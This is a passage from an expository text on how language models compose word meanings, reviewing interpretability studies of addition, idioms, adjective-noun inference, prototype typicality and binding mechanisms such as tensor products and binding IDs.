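Adding vectors loses their order, because u + v = v + u. Suppose each vector has four numbers, which stand for being a building, being an animal, living indoors and being meant for animals. Let "house" be (1, 0, 0, 0) and "dog" be (0, 1, 0, 0). Then "house dog" and "dog house" are both (1, 1, 0, 0), which represents something that is both a building and an animal.

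Weighted addition can tell them apart. With a weight of 0.5 on the first word and 1 on the second, "house dog" is (0.5, 1, 0, 0) and "dog house" is (1, 0.5, 0, 0). But this still makes the dog partly a building. Ridge regression can do better, because the matrix A lets a word contribute something different when it comes first. If A turns "building" into "living indoors" and "animal" into "meant for animals", and B leaves the second word as it is, then

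house dog = (0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0)

dog house = (0, 0, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0, 1).

Even so, each word's contribution doesn't depend on the other word. "Fair" would add the same thing to "fair refund" as to "fair hair", although the noun should determine which sense of "fair" applies.

A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, can overcome both limits. The activation at "dog" starts as a representation of "dog". Attention transforms information from "house" much as A does and adds it to that activation, in an amount that depends on both words. The MLP can then respond to the combination in a way that no sum of separate contributions from the two words can. For example, a unit might compute max(0, fair + refund − 1), where each word's value is 1 if present and 0 if not. It outputs 1 only when both are present, and the MLP can use that output to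 add "matches the loss" to the residual stream.

In a small experiment, a transformer learned a distinction that depends only on the order of symbols. For *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) invented a language with two patterns, BAA and ABA, where A and B each stand for a group of twenty symbols. One set of context symbols occurred only with BAA and another only with ABA. Both patterns contain two As and a B, so the model could not separate the two sets by counting symbols. It learned to distinguish A from B after 4,000 training steps and separated the context symbols after 39,200. In a control language where both sets occurred with ABA, a second model had not separated them after 1.5 million steps.

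Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured how much addition misses in models trained on English. They took words such as "walk" that occur as both noun and verb, averaged the activations for each use, and split every average into four parts:

average for a word in a class = overall mean + word effect + class effect + interaction

The interaction is what remains after the other three. In six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation among these averages before the first layer, and for 10 to 25 per cent by the last. These figures don't carry over directly to "fair refund", because a grammatical class is not a second word, but they suggest that an additive rule that fits early layers well will miss more in later ones. Some of the interaction may serve no purpose, because simple non-linear networks developed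 a little of it even when trained on purely additive artificial languages.

### What a high cosine leaves open

Nagar and colleagues also checked how close the sum "red" + "ball" comes to "red ball" compared with other phrases. They did this for 300 combinations of colours and nouns. With the Google and Mistral models, the order from most to least similar to "red ball" was roughly:

1. "red-colored ball"
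2. the sum of "red" and "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

The sum is therefore closer to the phrase than some full sentences with the same meaning. This is good evidence that the vectors for "red" and "ball" contain most of the information in the vector for "red ball", but much weaker evidence about how the model combines them.

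Cosine similarity needs a baseline. Addition scored 0.891 with BERT, higher than with any of the newer models, but BERT's vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar to each other. The researchers therefore measured how much the scores for real predictions differed from those for random pairs of compounds, on a scale from 0 to 1. On this measure, addition scored only 0.289 with BERT and about 0.82 with the other three models.

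Even with a good baseline, a phrase's cosine with the sum of its words' vectors does not show whether the phrase's vector reflects word order. Suppose the vectors for "house dog" and "dog house" each have a cosine of 0.85 with the sum of the two words' vectors. The cosine between the two phrases could then be anywhere from about 0.45 to 1, so they might be identical or might differ substantially in the part that addition fails to predict. None of the "red ball" comparisons reorders the same words to change the meaning, and colours are an easy case because a red ball is both red and a ball. A cosine also does not show whether a model makes correct inferences, such as that a fake gun is not a gun. For the refund letter, the small part of the vector that addition misses could include which customer gets the money.

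### No single merging layer

*Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2026) tests whether models merge each phrase into one representation at a particular layer. Its method, Constituent-Aware Pooling, replaces the activations of all the tokens in a word or phrase at a chosen layer with a single activation, such as their average, and the model continues with the shorter sequence. "A fair refund" would shrink from three activations to one. If the model has already merged the phrase by that layer, later layers should be able to work with the single activation, so pooling should do little harm.

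The researchers tested eight models with 124 million to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as naming a word from its definition. They scored each model only on questions it had previously answered correctly. Averaging only the pieces within each word reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 25 per cent near the start of the network, 6 per cent a quarter of the way through and 3 per cent at three quarters. For Gemma 2B, the losses at the same depths were 24, 16 and 31 per cent. Merging whole phrases caused sharp losses on tasks that required a synonym or a more general term. No layer marked a clear transition, so the researchers conclude that composition is spread over many layers.

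Keeping only the last token of each word did far more damage. When this was done a quarter of the way through Llama 3 8B, the model lost 95 per cent of its accuracy. This seems to conflict with the split-word experiments in Llama 2, where the last token held most of the information about a two-token word by the third layer. The two results can both be right if later layers still use the earlier tokens, which a successful patch at the last token does not rule out. Pooling also shortens the sequence and gives later layers averages that did not occur in training, so some of the loss may have nothing to do with composition. The experiment is good evidence against a single merging layer, but it does not show that models lack representations of phrases.

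### Counting independent choices

Researchers can also study composition without specifying a rule for it. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model's activations reflect how freely the words in a set of sentences combine. They generated sentences from a template with twelve slots and fifty possible words for each slot. In one version they filled every slot independently, which gives twelve free choices per sentence. In others they tied words together in blocks of two, three or four, so that "red" might always come with "cat", for example. This leaves six, four or three free choices.

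They then estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is the number of independent quantities needed to locate a point among them. A coiled wire fills three-dimensional space, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. The estimate compares each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour with its distance to the second nearest. In *d* dimensions, the share of points whose second neighbour is more than *m* times as far away as the first is

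share = m⁻ᵈ

With m = 2, this is half of all points in one dimension but only about one in a thousand in ten dimensions.

In Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations had an intrinsic dimension in the tens, although they spread over many more linear dimensions, up to thousands in the larger models. The intrinsic dimension was higher when the words combined more freely. Shuffling the words within each sentence made it collapse, even though shuffling would not change a plain sum of the word vectors. In the Pythia models, shuffling first had this effect after about 1,000 training steps, around when scores on language tasks began to rise.

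Lee and colleagues interpret intrinsic dimension as a measure of meaningful composition. The collapse on shuffled text fits that interpretation, but it could also happen because such text is unlike the training data. The measure describes a whole set of sentences and doesn't identify what any dimension represents. It could reflect that refunds and customers vary independently without showing how the model pairs them.

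### Phrases a model stores whole

Some phrases have meanings that no general rule for combining words could produce. "A piece of cake" can mean that something was easy, but "a slice of cake" cannot. Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared both phrases with "That was easy" in Gemma 2 2B. By layer 4, the idiom had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with "easy", while variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below 0.45. Attention moved information between the words in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning appeared at the last token in layers 3 to 5.

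The model processes idioms in much the same way as other phrases, with attention first and the MLP afterwards, but the final step differs. To retrieve an idiom, the model has to recognise a particular sequence of words, so replacing one of them with a near-synonym can prevent retrieval. Building a new phrase instead requires an operation that works for many words, so replacing "fair" with "generous" should change the result predictably.

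The model keeps an idiom's literal meaning available even after it retrieves the figurative one. Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, studied 245 idioms in Llama 3.2 1B, using sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". They disabled parts of the model and measured whether it became more likely to continue with words like "sick", which fit the figurative reading, or "angry", which fit the literal one. Disabling attention or the MLP in the first few layers made the figurative reading less likely and the literal one more likely. Patching showed that the figurative reading travels mainly through the word after the idiom, "because", while the literal reading reaches the end of the sentence more directly.

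Names and long words also behave like units. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the last token of "Neil Young" or "northeastern" loses information about the individual tokens within a few layers. However, not every such word has a stored entry. In *From Tokens to Words* (2024), researchers inserted the activation from a word's last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. For 22.6 per cent of multi-token words, the model failed to repeat the word whichever layer the activation came from.

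Even phrases whose meaning can be worked out from their words can become partly stored as single units if they are common enough. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases*, trained a probe to recognise the preposition "up" and applied it to thousands of phrases like "pick up". In OLMo-3 7B and three smaller models, the more frequent the phrase, the less its "up" resembled the ordinary preposition. To test whether this was because "up" means something different in common phrases, the researchers trained a second probe that also had to recognise the letters "up" in words like "cup" and "puppy". The effect of frequency remained.

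Models store the meanings of phrases to varying degrees. "Full refund" is a stock phrase in shop policies, so a model may partly retrieve its meaning, but it probably has to build most of the meaning of "fair refund" from the two words. An experiment that swaps one phrase for the other would then change both the meaning and how the model arrives at it.

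## Tests of the two theories on language models

A model should infer that a fair refund is a refund but that an alleged overcharge may not be an overcharge, whether it builds the meaning of each phrase or retrieves it. Researchers have tested such inferences and several predictions of the two theories, though they have examined models' answers more often than their activations.

### Inferences from an adjective and a noun

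Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, gave twelve models three kinds of question. In AddOne, the model has to decide whether a sentence with an adjective entails the same sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" entails "The runner set a record", but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not entail "The thief was arrested". In PLANE, the model has to decide whether the adjective still applies when a more general noun replaces the original. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal. In CompComb, which has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", the model has to choose which of the two longer words is closer in meaning to the shortest.

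The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters and came from four families. Each family supplied a base model, a version with further training to follow instructions, and a larger model. Their scores on AddOne, out of 100, varied wildly:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 77.97 | 18.01 | 78.49 |
| CodeLlama | 78.49 | 75.36 | 54.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.58 | 20.87 | 12.62 |
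| Gemma 2 | 78.49 | 29.61 | 59.76 |

It looks as if instruction tuning destroyed Llama 2's grasp of adjectives, but the repeated figure of 78.49 suggests a duller explanation. The scores are weighted F1. For each answer, F1 combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the questions with that answer it gets), and the weighted version averages the results by how common each answer is. Suppose a share *p* of the questions have the answer "yes" and a model says "yes" to everything. Its precision for "yes" is *p*, its recall is 1, and it scores nothing for "no", so

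score = p × 2p ÷ (1 + p).

The formula gives 78.49 when *p* is about 0.85, and three models obtained exactly that score. On PLANE, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the formula's value when the two answers are equally common. These models were probably giving the same answer to every question. If so, tuning may only have changed which answer Llama 2 gives, and its score fell sharply because the new answer is usually wrong.

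The activations gave more consistent results. At every fifth layer, Dhar and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether the inference holds, and for CompComb they compared the cosines between the words' vectors. The results beat a random baseline in all the models and changed little with model size or tuning. On AddOne and PLANE, they were typically best in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that models consistently encode compositional knowledge but express it unreliably.

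The probes do not show that the models use this information, or even that they compute the inference. A probe learns from labelled examples, about 4,500 for AddOne and 60,000 for PLANE, so it can learn to predict an inference that the model never computes. It might only recognise the adjective and learn that "alleged" goes with "no" and "new" with "yes". On AddOne, a probe that always output "yes" would also beat a random baseline. Even if the model does compute the inference and the probe detects it, the inference may have no effect on the model's answer. Dhar and colleagues accept this last point and suggest activation patching as the next step. A researcher could run "The tall thief was arrested", overwrite the activation at "thief" with its counterpart from the sentence about the alleged thief, and check whether the model stops inferring that a thief was arrested.

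### Is a fake crowd a crowd?

Another weakness of PLANE is that it sorts adjectives into fixed classes. Linguists have traditionally classed "fake" as privative, but a fake watch is usually a watch, whereas a counterfeit dollar bill is not a dollar bill. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, point out that the same adjective can support either conclusion depending on the noun and the context, so tests built on such classes may be ill-defined.

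They compared models with human ratings from their earlier study, sometimes called FakeReef after the question of whether a fake reef is still a reef. People had answered such questions about 798 adjective-noun pairs on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". 180 of these pairs never occur in C4, a large collection of web text, so they were probably new to both people and models. Another 28 pairs each had two short stories, one in which the thing counts as an instance of the noun and one in which it doesn't. For example, a fake crowd of paid actors may well be a crowd, but one made of painted dummies probably isn't.

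When given a story as context, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral gave the intended answer about as often as people did. All the models except Llama 2 70B did roughly as well on unseen pairs as on common ones. Only six of the 28 pairs were unseen, but in the larger set of ratings, the frequency of a pair also had no detectable effect on how closely Llama 3 70B matched people. Ross and colleagues also tried to predict each rating from those of similar common pairs, as someone might reason that a fake handbag is a handbag because a fake watch is a watch. The larger models did better than this method, so they were probably doing more than simple analogy.

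Without a story, people disagree, and a model should ideally reproduce the spread of their ratings. Ross and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the distribution of people's ratings, Q the model's probabilities for the five answers, and M the average of the two, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M).

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical. When they share no answers, M at each answer is half the probability given by the one distribution that includes it, so every logarithm equals 1 and the result is 1. This happened with "homemade cat", where people spread their ratings fairly evenly over the four lower answers, presumably because many imagined a knitted cat, while Llama 3 70B put almost all its probability on "definitely yes".

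Over the whole set, Llama 3 70B had the lowest average divergence, 0.17, and stayed within 0.25 for about three quarters of the pairs. Much of this success came from easy cases such as "multicoloured flower". For adjectives like "fake" its average was 0.26, worse than the 0.20 that a model would get by giving all five answers equal probability. When asked whether artificial intelligence is intelligence, most models chose "definitely yes", while people tended to choose "probably yes".

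Part of the difference may arise because each person imagines and rates a particular example. Ross and colleagues therefore had Llama 3 70B write twelve stories about each pair and give a rating for each one. In its stories about a fake crowd, it rated costumed fans hired for a video game launch as a crowd, but not mannequins at a Christmas market. The method lowered the divergence for some phrases, such as "homemade cat" (from 1.00 to 0.33), but the average over all pairs rose to 0.24, so the overall fit got worse.

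The results on unseen pairs support the compositional theory's claim about productivity, at least as far as the models' answers are concerned. The influence of context need not count against the theory. "Fake" could have the same meaning in every context, "made to pass for", and whether the thing also belongs to the category would then depend on the facts about it. The results do rule out a rule that bases the inference on the adjective alone. Ross and colleagues leave open whether the models compose meanings or use some other heuristic that works on new pairs.

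Novelty matters more when a phrase does not state how its words are related. In *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023), GPT-3 explained familiar pairs of nouns, such as "access road", and people judged more than 95 per cent of its explanations acceptable. It did significantly worse on rare or new pairs like "chocolate crocodile", although still better than people. Its explanations often overlapped with text on the web, and copying helped less with the new pairs. To explain "chocolate crocodile", a reader has to know that people mould chocolate into animal shapes, which the phrase's grammar does not show.

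### Do models know a typical bird?

Prototype theory predicts that a model's activations for robins lie closer to the centre of the bird category than its activations for penguins. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested more than forty models with up to 72 billion parameters on ratings from the 1970s, including Eleanor Rosch's. The ratings cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

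The models recovered the categories moderately well. When an algorithm grouped the items by their activations, the groups agreed with the human categories at about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models captured typicality poorly. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT, an older and much smaller model, but below 0.15 for most of the models that generate text, including the Llama and Qwen families. The layers that separated the categories best matched the typicality ratings even less well than the embeddings before the first layer did.

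This is evidence against a simple match between distance and typicality, but the test covers only part of the theory. The vector for the word "bird" may not be near the average of the vectors for birds, because it also has to represent information the model uses to predict the text around that word. Comparing each item with the average of its category would test the prediction more directly.

Shani and colleagues go on to argue that models compress concepts more aggressively than people do. They score any grouping of items by

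L = complexity + β × distortion,

where a lower score is better. Complexity is the number of bits that an item's group provides about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four have a complexity of 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the possibilities. Distortion is the average squared distance of the items from the centre of their group, and β sets how much it counts. Groups computed from the models' vectors scored lower than human categories in every comparison, which Shani and colleagues take to mean that models give up nuance for efficiency. However, the grouping algorithm, k-means, works by minimising this very distortion. It therefore has an advantage over categories that people formed for purposes such as cooking or avoiding snakes, and the result is weaker evidence about the models than it seems. Nor did the scores predict how well a model did on a general knowledge test.

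Models' answers are somewhat more sensitive to typicality than these distances are. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, asked 365 Italian speakers to list kinds of 187 everyday things, such as dogs and drinking glasses. They treated the examples that came to mind most readily as the most typical. They checked whether a sentence like "A glass tumbler is a type of glass" was more predictable to models than the same sentence about a shot glass. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of eight models overall, preferred the more readily named example in 61 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on how many examples people had produced for the category, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Llama did better when one example clearly dominated people's lists.

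When the models had to produce their own examples, at most a quarter of their top choices matched people's. They also invented examples, such as the thirteen-armed candelabrum that Llama 3.1 70B derived from the real "five-armed candelabrum", and the "red California fir" it listed. These mistakes bear on the dispute between the theories because the model combined words productively without checking the results against its information about candelabra and firs. Italian makes up a small part of most models' training data, so the test probably understates what they can do in English. Pedrotti and colleagues cite English results from 2024 in which ChatGPT's typicality ratings agreed with people's at 0.60 to 0.64.

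The most favourable evidence for graded concepts in activations comes from *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked Llama 3 70B to name objects from descriptions, such as the moon from a description of a round, glowing object in the night sky. After 24 worked examples, the model named the right object 89 per cent of the time. The researchers then assigned each object to the category with the nearest prototype, using the activation the model had computed from the description instead of the vector for a single word. They were right for 90.6 per cent of objects, compared with 77.9 per cent with older word vectors. The activations also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast various animals are, with a median correlation of 0.82 over 52 combinations of category and scale.

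These figures do not contradict Shani and colleagues' weak correlations, because placing an ostrich among the birds is easier than judging how typical a bird it is, and a description provides far more information than a name. The prototype method's success does not show that the model stores prototypes, because a method based on exemplar theory, according to which people compare a new item with remembered examples instead of a summary, did about equally well. Xu and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a description changed the model's predictions, so the activations reflect some of the description's structure, but the researchers leave compositional structure to future work. They add that a model may not use these representations when it writes ordinary text.

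### Peeled apples

*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses 12,315 phrase-property pairs to test whether models can identify which properties a phrase gains, keeps or loses. A component property comes from one of the parts, as when a green apple is good for you because apples are. An emergent property comes only from the combination, like the whiteness of a peeled apple. A cancelled property is one that the combination removes, such as the crispness of an apple once it is rotten.

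They asked models to name an emergent property of a phrase and scored the answer by

emergence = relevance to the phrase − the higher of its relevance to the two parts,

with negative results set to zero. Take "apple on a toothpick", with made-up values. If "unstable" has a relevance of 0.9 to the phrase, 0.1 to "apple" and 0.3 to "toothpick", it scores 0.6. "Delicious" scores zero, because apples are delicious anyway. For cancelled properties the subtraction runs the other way. In a third task, the models received a noun and an emergent property and had to invent a suitable phrase. The scores below are out of 100:

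| | Emergent property | Cancelled property | Inventing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |

The models found properties that suited the phrase, but these often suited one of its parts too. They were better at cancellation, where o1 clearly beat the students. The models all date from 2024, so the gaps may have closed since. The comparison is also rough, because there were only five students, GPT-4o did the scoring, and the annotators agreed only modestly on what counts as emergent. However, GPT-4o's relevance scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings, and the students still beat GPT-4o on emergent properties when people scored a small sample.

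GPT-4o was worse at identifying where a property comes from than at judging whether the phrase has it. Given a phrase and a property, it chose the right type 56 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for people. It correctly labelled 90 per cent of emergent properties, but it also labelled 60 per cent of component properties as emergent, so the 90 per cent partly reflects overuse of the label. It correctly labelled only 45 per cent of cancelled properties.

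Song and colleagues also had models gather related concepts before answering, partly from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. This raised GPT-4o's score for emergent properties to 45.8 and for cancelled ones to 63.3. Step-by-step reasoning alone helped less. The improvement fits prototype theorists' weaker principle, which allows for general knowledge. It does not show whether models use that knowledge during composition or only afterwards, because these experiments did not measure activations.

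### The missing pet fish experiment

No known study directly tests the pet fish effect on a language model. *The Pet-Fish problem on the World-Wide Web* (2010) comes nearest, reporting a closely related effect in web page text. Since models train on such text, they could learn the link between "guppy" and "pet fish" without combining any concepts.

The guppy is a poor test case, because later experiments with people failed to find the effect for it. A better test would use cases of what *The Guppy Effect as Interference* (2012) calls double overextension, in which people rate an item as more typical of the combination than of either part. Prototype theory fails to predict such cases, and *Contextualizing concepts using a mathematical generalization of the quantum formalism* (2013) explains that exemplar theory does too, since a guppy is unlikely to be among the first examples of a pet or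 a fish that come to mind.

A more serious difficulty is that a test based on cosines would almost certainly succeed. Suppose a model represented "pet fish" by simply adding the vectors for "pet" and "fish", both of length one. If a goldfish has cosine *a* with "pet" and *b* with "fish", and the two words have cosine *c* with each other, then its cosine with the sum is

(a + b) ÷ √(2 + 2c).

With *a* and *b* both 0.5 and *c* at 0, the goldfish scores 0.71 as a pet fish, well above its score for either word. Whenever *a* and *b* are equal and positive, the score for the combination is higher than for either word, unless the two words have identical vectors. The gap is larger when the words have less in common, much as people's ratings rose more for brown apples than for sliced ones. The formula even scores a shape halfway between a circle and a square higher as a "round square" than as a "round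 circle", because "round" overlaps more with "circle".

Addition is a fully compositional rule, so finding the effect in a model's activations would not favour prototypes, but only show that the model combines representations rather than scores. James Hampton's experiment with sports and games would be more informative. A researcher could ask a model whether chess is a sport, whether it is a game, and, in a separate conversation, whether it is a sport which is a game. If the model regularly accepted the combination but rejected one of its parts, it would be trading off one set of features against the other, as Hampton's subjects did. Patching could then show whether the same trade-off occurs in the activations or only in the wording of the answer.

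### Defaults that context can override

Set against what each theory predicts, the results divide as follows.

| Prediction | Theory | Evidence from models |
|---|---|---|
| Words combine correctly in unseen phrases | Compositional | Good for adjectives with nouns, in answers only |
| The model uses the inference that a probe can read | Compositional | No causal test yet |
| Typical members lie nearest the centre of a category | Prototype | Weak for single words; graded features are clearer in activations from full descriptions |
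| Phrases gain and lose properties through general knowledge | Prototype, and compositional if the knowledge enters later | Present in answers, with many errors; no evidence on timing |
| Strength on one feature makes up for weakness on another | Prototype | No test found |

The evidence on new phrases favors the compositional theory, while graded features give the prototype theory some support. Neither theory alone explains the whole pattern. In a hybrid theory, the representation of a noun would include its typical features by default, and the modifier or the rest of the context could override them. For example, the representation of "apple" would include redness unless "peeled" removed it. This resembles the model of Smith and colleagues, except that the language model's knowledge of apples would determine which features change.

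Several of the errors look like defaults that should have been overridden. Llama 3 70B treated a homemade cat as a cat because homemade things usually are what their names suggest, and GPT-4o missed more than half of the cancelled properties. A short story was enough to change the better models' judgments about fake things, as the hybrid predicts. In the refund letter, the default might be that a refund returns the full price. If "fair" is too weak to override it, the model will offer the older customer a full refund, even if half the price would have been fair.

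Word order can be used to test the idea on activations. In "peeled apple", the model has already processed "peeled" when it reaches "apple", so it can leave out the redness from the start. In "an apple that someone has peeled", it reaches "apple" first, so any correction has to appear at later words. If the hybrid is right, a probe for redness should respond at "apple" in the second phrase but only weakly in the first, and by the end of both phrases the model should treat the apple as white. Patching the activation at "apple" from the second phrase into the first should then make the model more likely to call the peeled apple red.

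A test of the two theories needs predictions made in advance, because a theory with both defaults and exceptions can explain almost any answer afterwards. The researcher would have to say which features a noun brings with it, and how strongly, before looking at the phrase. When a modifier is unrelated to a feature, a probe might find that the feature weakens slightly, as it does for people, who are a little less sure that feathered ravens are black than that ravens are black. Or the feature might stay at full strength until something contradicts it.

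## How a model records which property belongs to which thing

A model has to adjust the meaning of only one noun to represent a peeled apple. The refund instruction has two customers and two remedies, so the model must also record which remedy goes to which customer. Psychologists and AI researchers call this the binding problem. Mixing up the remedies could be worse than misjudging an amount, because the money could go to the wrong person even if every phrase in the letter is right.

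Adding up vectors for "older", "younger", "refund" and "apology" does not record which customer gets the refund, because the total is the same either way. Fodor and Pylyshyn made this point with their two couples.

### Multiplying fillers by roles

Paul Smolensky's tensor product splits each fact into a filler and the role it fills. In the refund instruction, the remedies can be the fillers and the customers the roles. Suppose that two numbers are enough for each:

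refund = (1, 0), apology = (0, 1)

older = (0.6, 0.8), younger = (0.8, −0.6)

To bind the refund to the older customer, multiply each number in one vector by each number in the other. The result is a small table, written here with a semicolon between its rows:

refund × older = (0.6, 0.8; 0, 0)

apology × younger = (0, 0; 0.8, −0.6)

The whole instruction is the sum of the two tables, (0.6, 0.8; 0.8, −0.6). To find out what the older customer gets, take the dot product of each row with the vector for "older":

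(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8, 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8) = (1, 0)

This is the vector for the refund. The same calculation with "younger" gives (0, 1), the vector for the apology. If the instruction had swapped the remedies, the sum would have been (0.8, −0.6; 0.6, 0.8), and the calculation with "older" would have given the apology.

The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Role vectors that are not at right angles need a separate set of vectors to read the fillers back, and this set exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

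The drawback of a tensor product is its size, which is the filler's number of dimensions multiplied by the role's. If fillers and roles each had 4,096 dimensions, one product would contain almost 17 million numbers, and nesting a role inside another role would multiply that by 4,096 again.

### Cheaper ways to bind

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a cheaper method, which uses one matrix for each role:

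activation = A × refund + B × apology

Here A stands for "what the older customer gets" and B for "what the younger customer gets". The result has no more dimensions than the input vectors. Ridge regression on compound nouns used the same formula, with one matrix for the first word and another for the second. This method is less accurate because each concept needs a separate direction for every role it can fill. These directions share the same space, so reading one picks up a little of the others. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features, and a search for directions could list them as unrelated concepts.

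The two methods are closely related. If a model uses a fixed linear map to compress a tensor product into an ordinary activation, each role ends up with its own matrix, which is exactly the formula the other method uses.

Zhang and McCoy tested compressed tensor products on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with subject, verb and object as the roles. They fitted the formula to the activation at the full stop in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, and it accounted for more than 60 per cent of the variation in each model. They also used it to build patches that changed the subject of a sentence. Across layers and tokens, the effects of these artificial patches correlated above 0.999 with those of real ones.

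The patching result is weaker support for tensor products than it seems. The sentences used only 82 different words and three roles, while the formula used for patching had 128 dimensions for words and 4 for roles. That is enough to give every word-role pairing its own unrelated vector, as a lookup table would. A better test is whether the formula predicts activations for pairings it was not fitted to. Zhang and McCoy report that it did in an exploratory experiment.

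*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* applies the idea to the model that learned Othello. Its probe has one vector for each of the 64 squares and one for each of the three things a square can hold (nothing, the current player's stone or the opponent's stone). Ordinary probes would have a separate direction for each of the 192 combinations.

### Tags that link two words

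A model can leave "older" and "refund" at their own tokens and mark both with the same tag, so it doesn't have to fit the whole instruction into one activation. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found evidence of such tags, which they call binding IDs. Most later work on the question builds on theirs.

Their main experiments used LLaMA 30B, an early open model from Meta, and prompts that placed, for example, Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, without naming either city. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the activation at each name or country is a simple sum:

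activation = vector for the word + vector for the tag

Alice and France would share one tag, and Bob and Thailand another. To answer a question about Bob, the model would retrieve the country with Bob's tag.

To isolate the tags, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations at the second country over many prompts and subtracted the average at the first. This cancels out the individual countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which swapped only the countries' tags. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second, as expected if the model now assigns each person the other's country. Swapping the names' tags instead had the same effect. When they swapped both, the names and countries matched again and accuracy returned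 to 0.97 and 0.99. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

The recovery is the most convincing part of the experiment, because damage to the model could explain the wrong answers, but further damage would not correct them.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and binding IDs taken from one task also worked in others. However, they found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

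The tags work only because the words stay at separate tokens. If a model added all four tagged words of the refund instruction into one activation, the total would be the same whichever customer got the refund, because it would contain each word once and each tag twice. An experimenter who averages activations over a whole instruction therefore can't detect this kind of binding.

### What the tags contain

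*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) found that the tags largely record the order in which things are mentioned. The prompts listed the contents of seven boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the activations for the boxes lined up along one direction, from first to last. Moving the activation for Box Z one step along this direction tended to make the model answer that Box Z held the stone instead of the coffee, and moving it further led to the map and later objects. The steps were not perfectly even, and the model sometimes repeated or skipped an object. Similar directions exist in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

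An item's place in a list is different from its position in the text. Feng and Steinhardt had altered the model's information about each word's position, and its answers barely changed. A tag that means "second in the list" fits both results, because it stays the same however many words come before the item.

Order turns out to be reliable only for short lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and designed a patch that separates three ways of finding an answer. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe jam, Pete pie and Tim tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The patch comes from a prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. It replaces the activation at the last token of the original prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer. What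 the model then answers shows what the activation contained:

| Answer after the patch | What the activation carried |
|---|---|
| Jam | "The second person in the list" |
| Ale | "Whatever belongs to Ann" |
| Pie | A pointer to the word "pie" itself |
| Tea | Nothing that affects the answer |

With twenty people in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied on order for the first and last entries, but order explained only about 20 per cent of its answers in the middle. The order signal was imprecise there and often led to a neighbouring entry, so the model depended more on the name or the pointer. A formula that combined all three signals matched the model's probabilities with a similarity of 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula that used only order, and treated it as exact, scored 0.44, which was lower than the score for treating every answer as equally likely.

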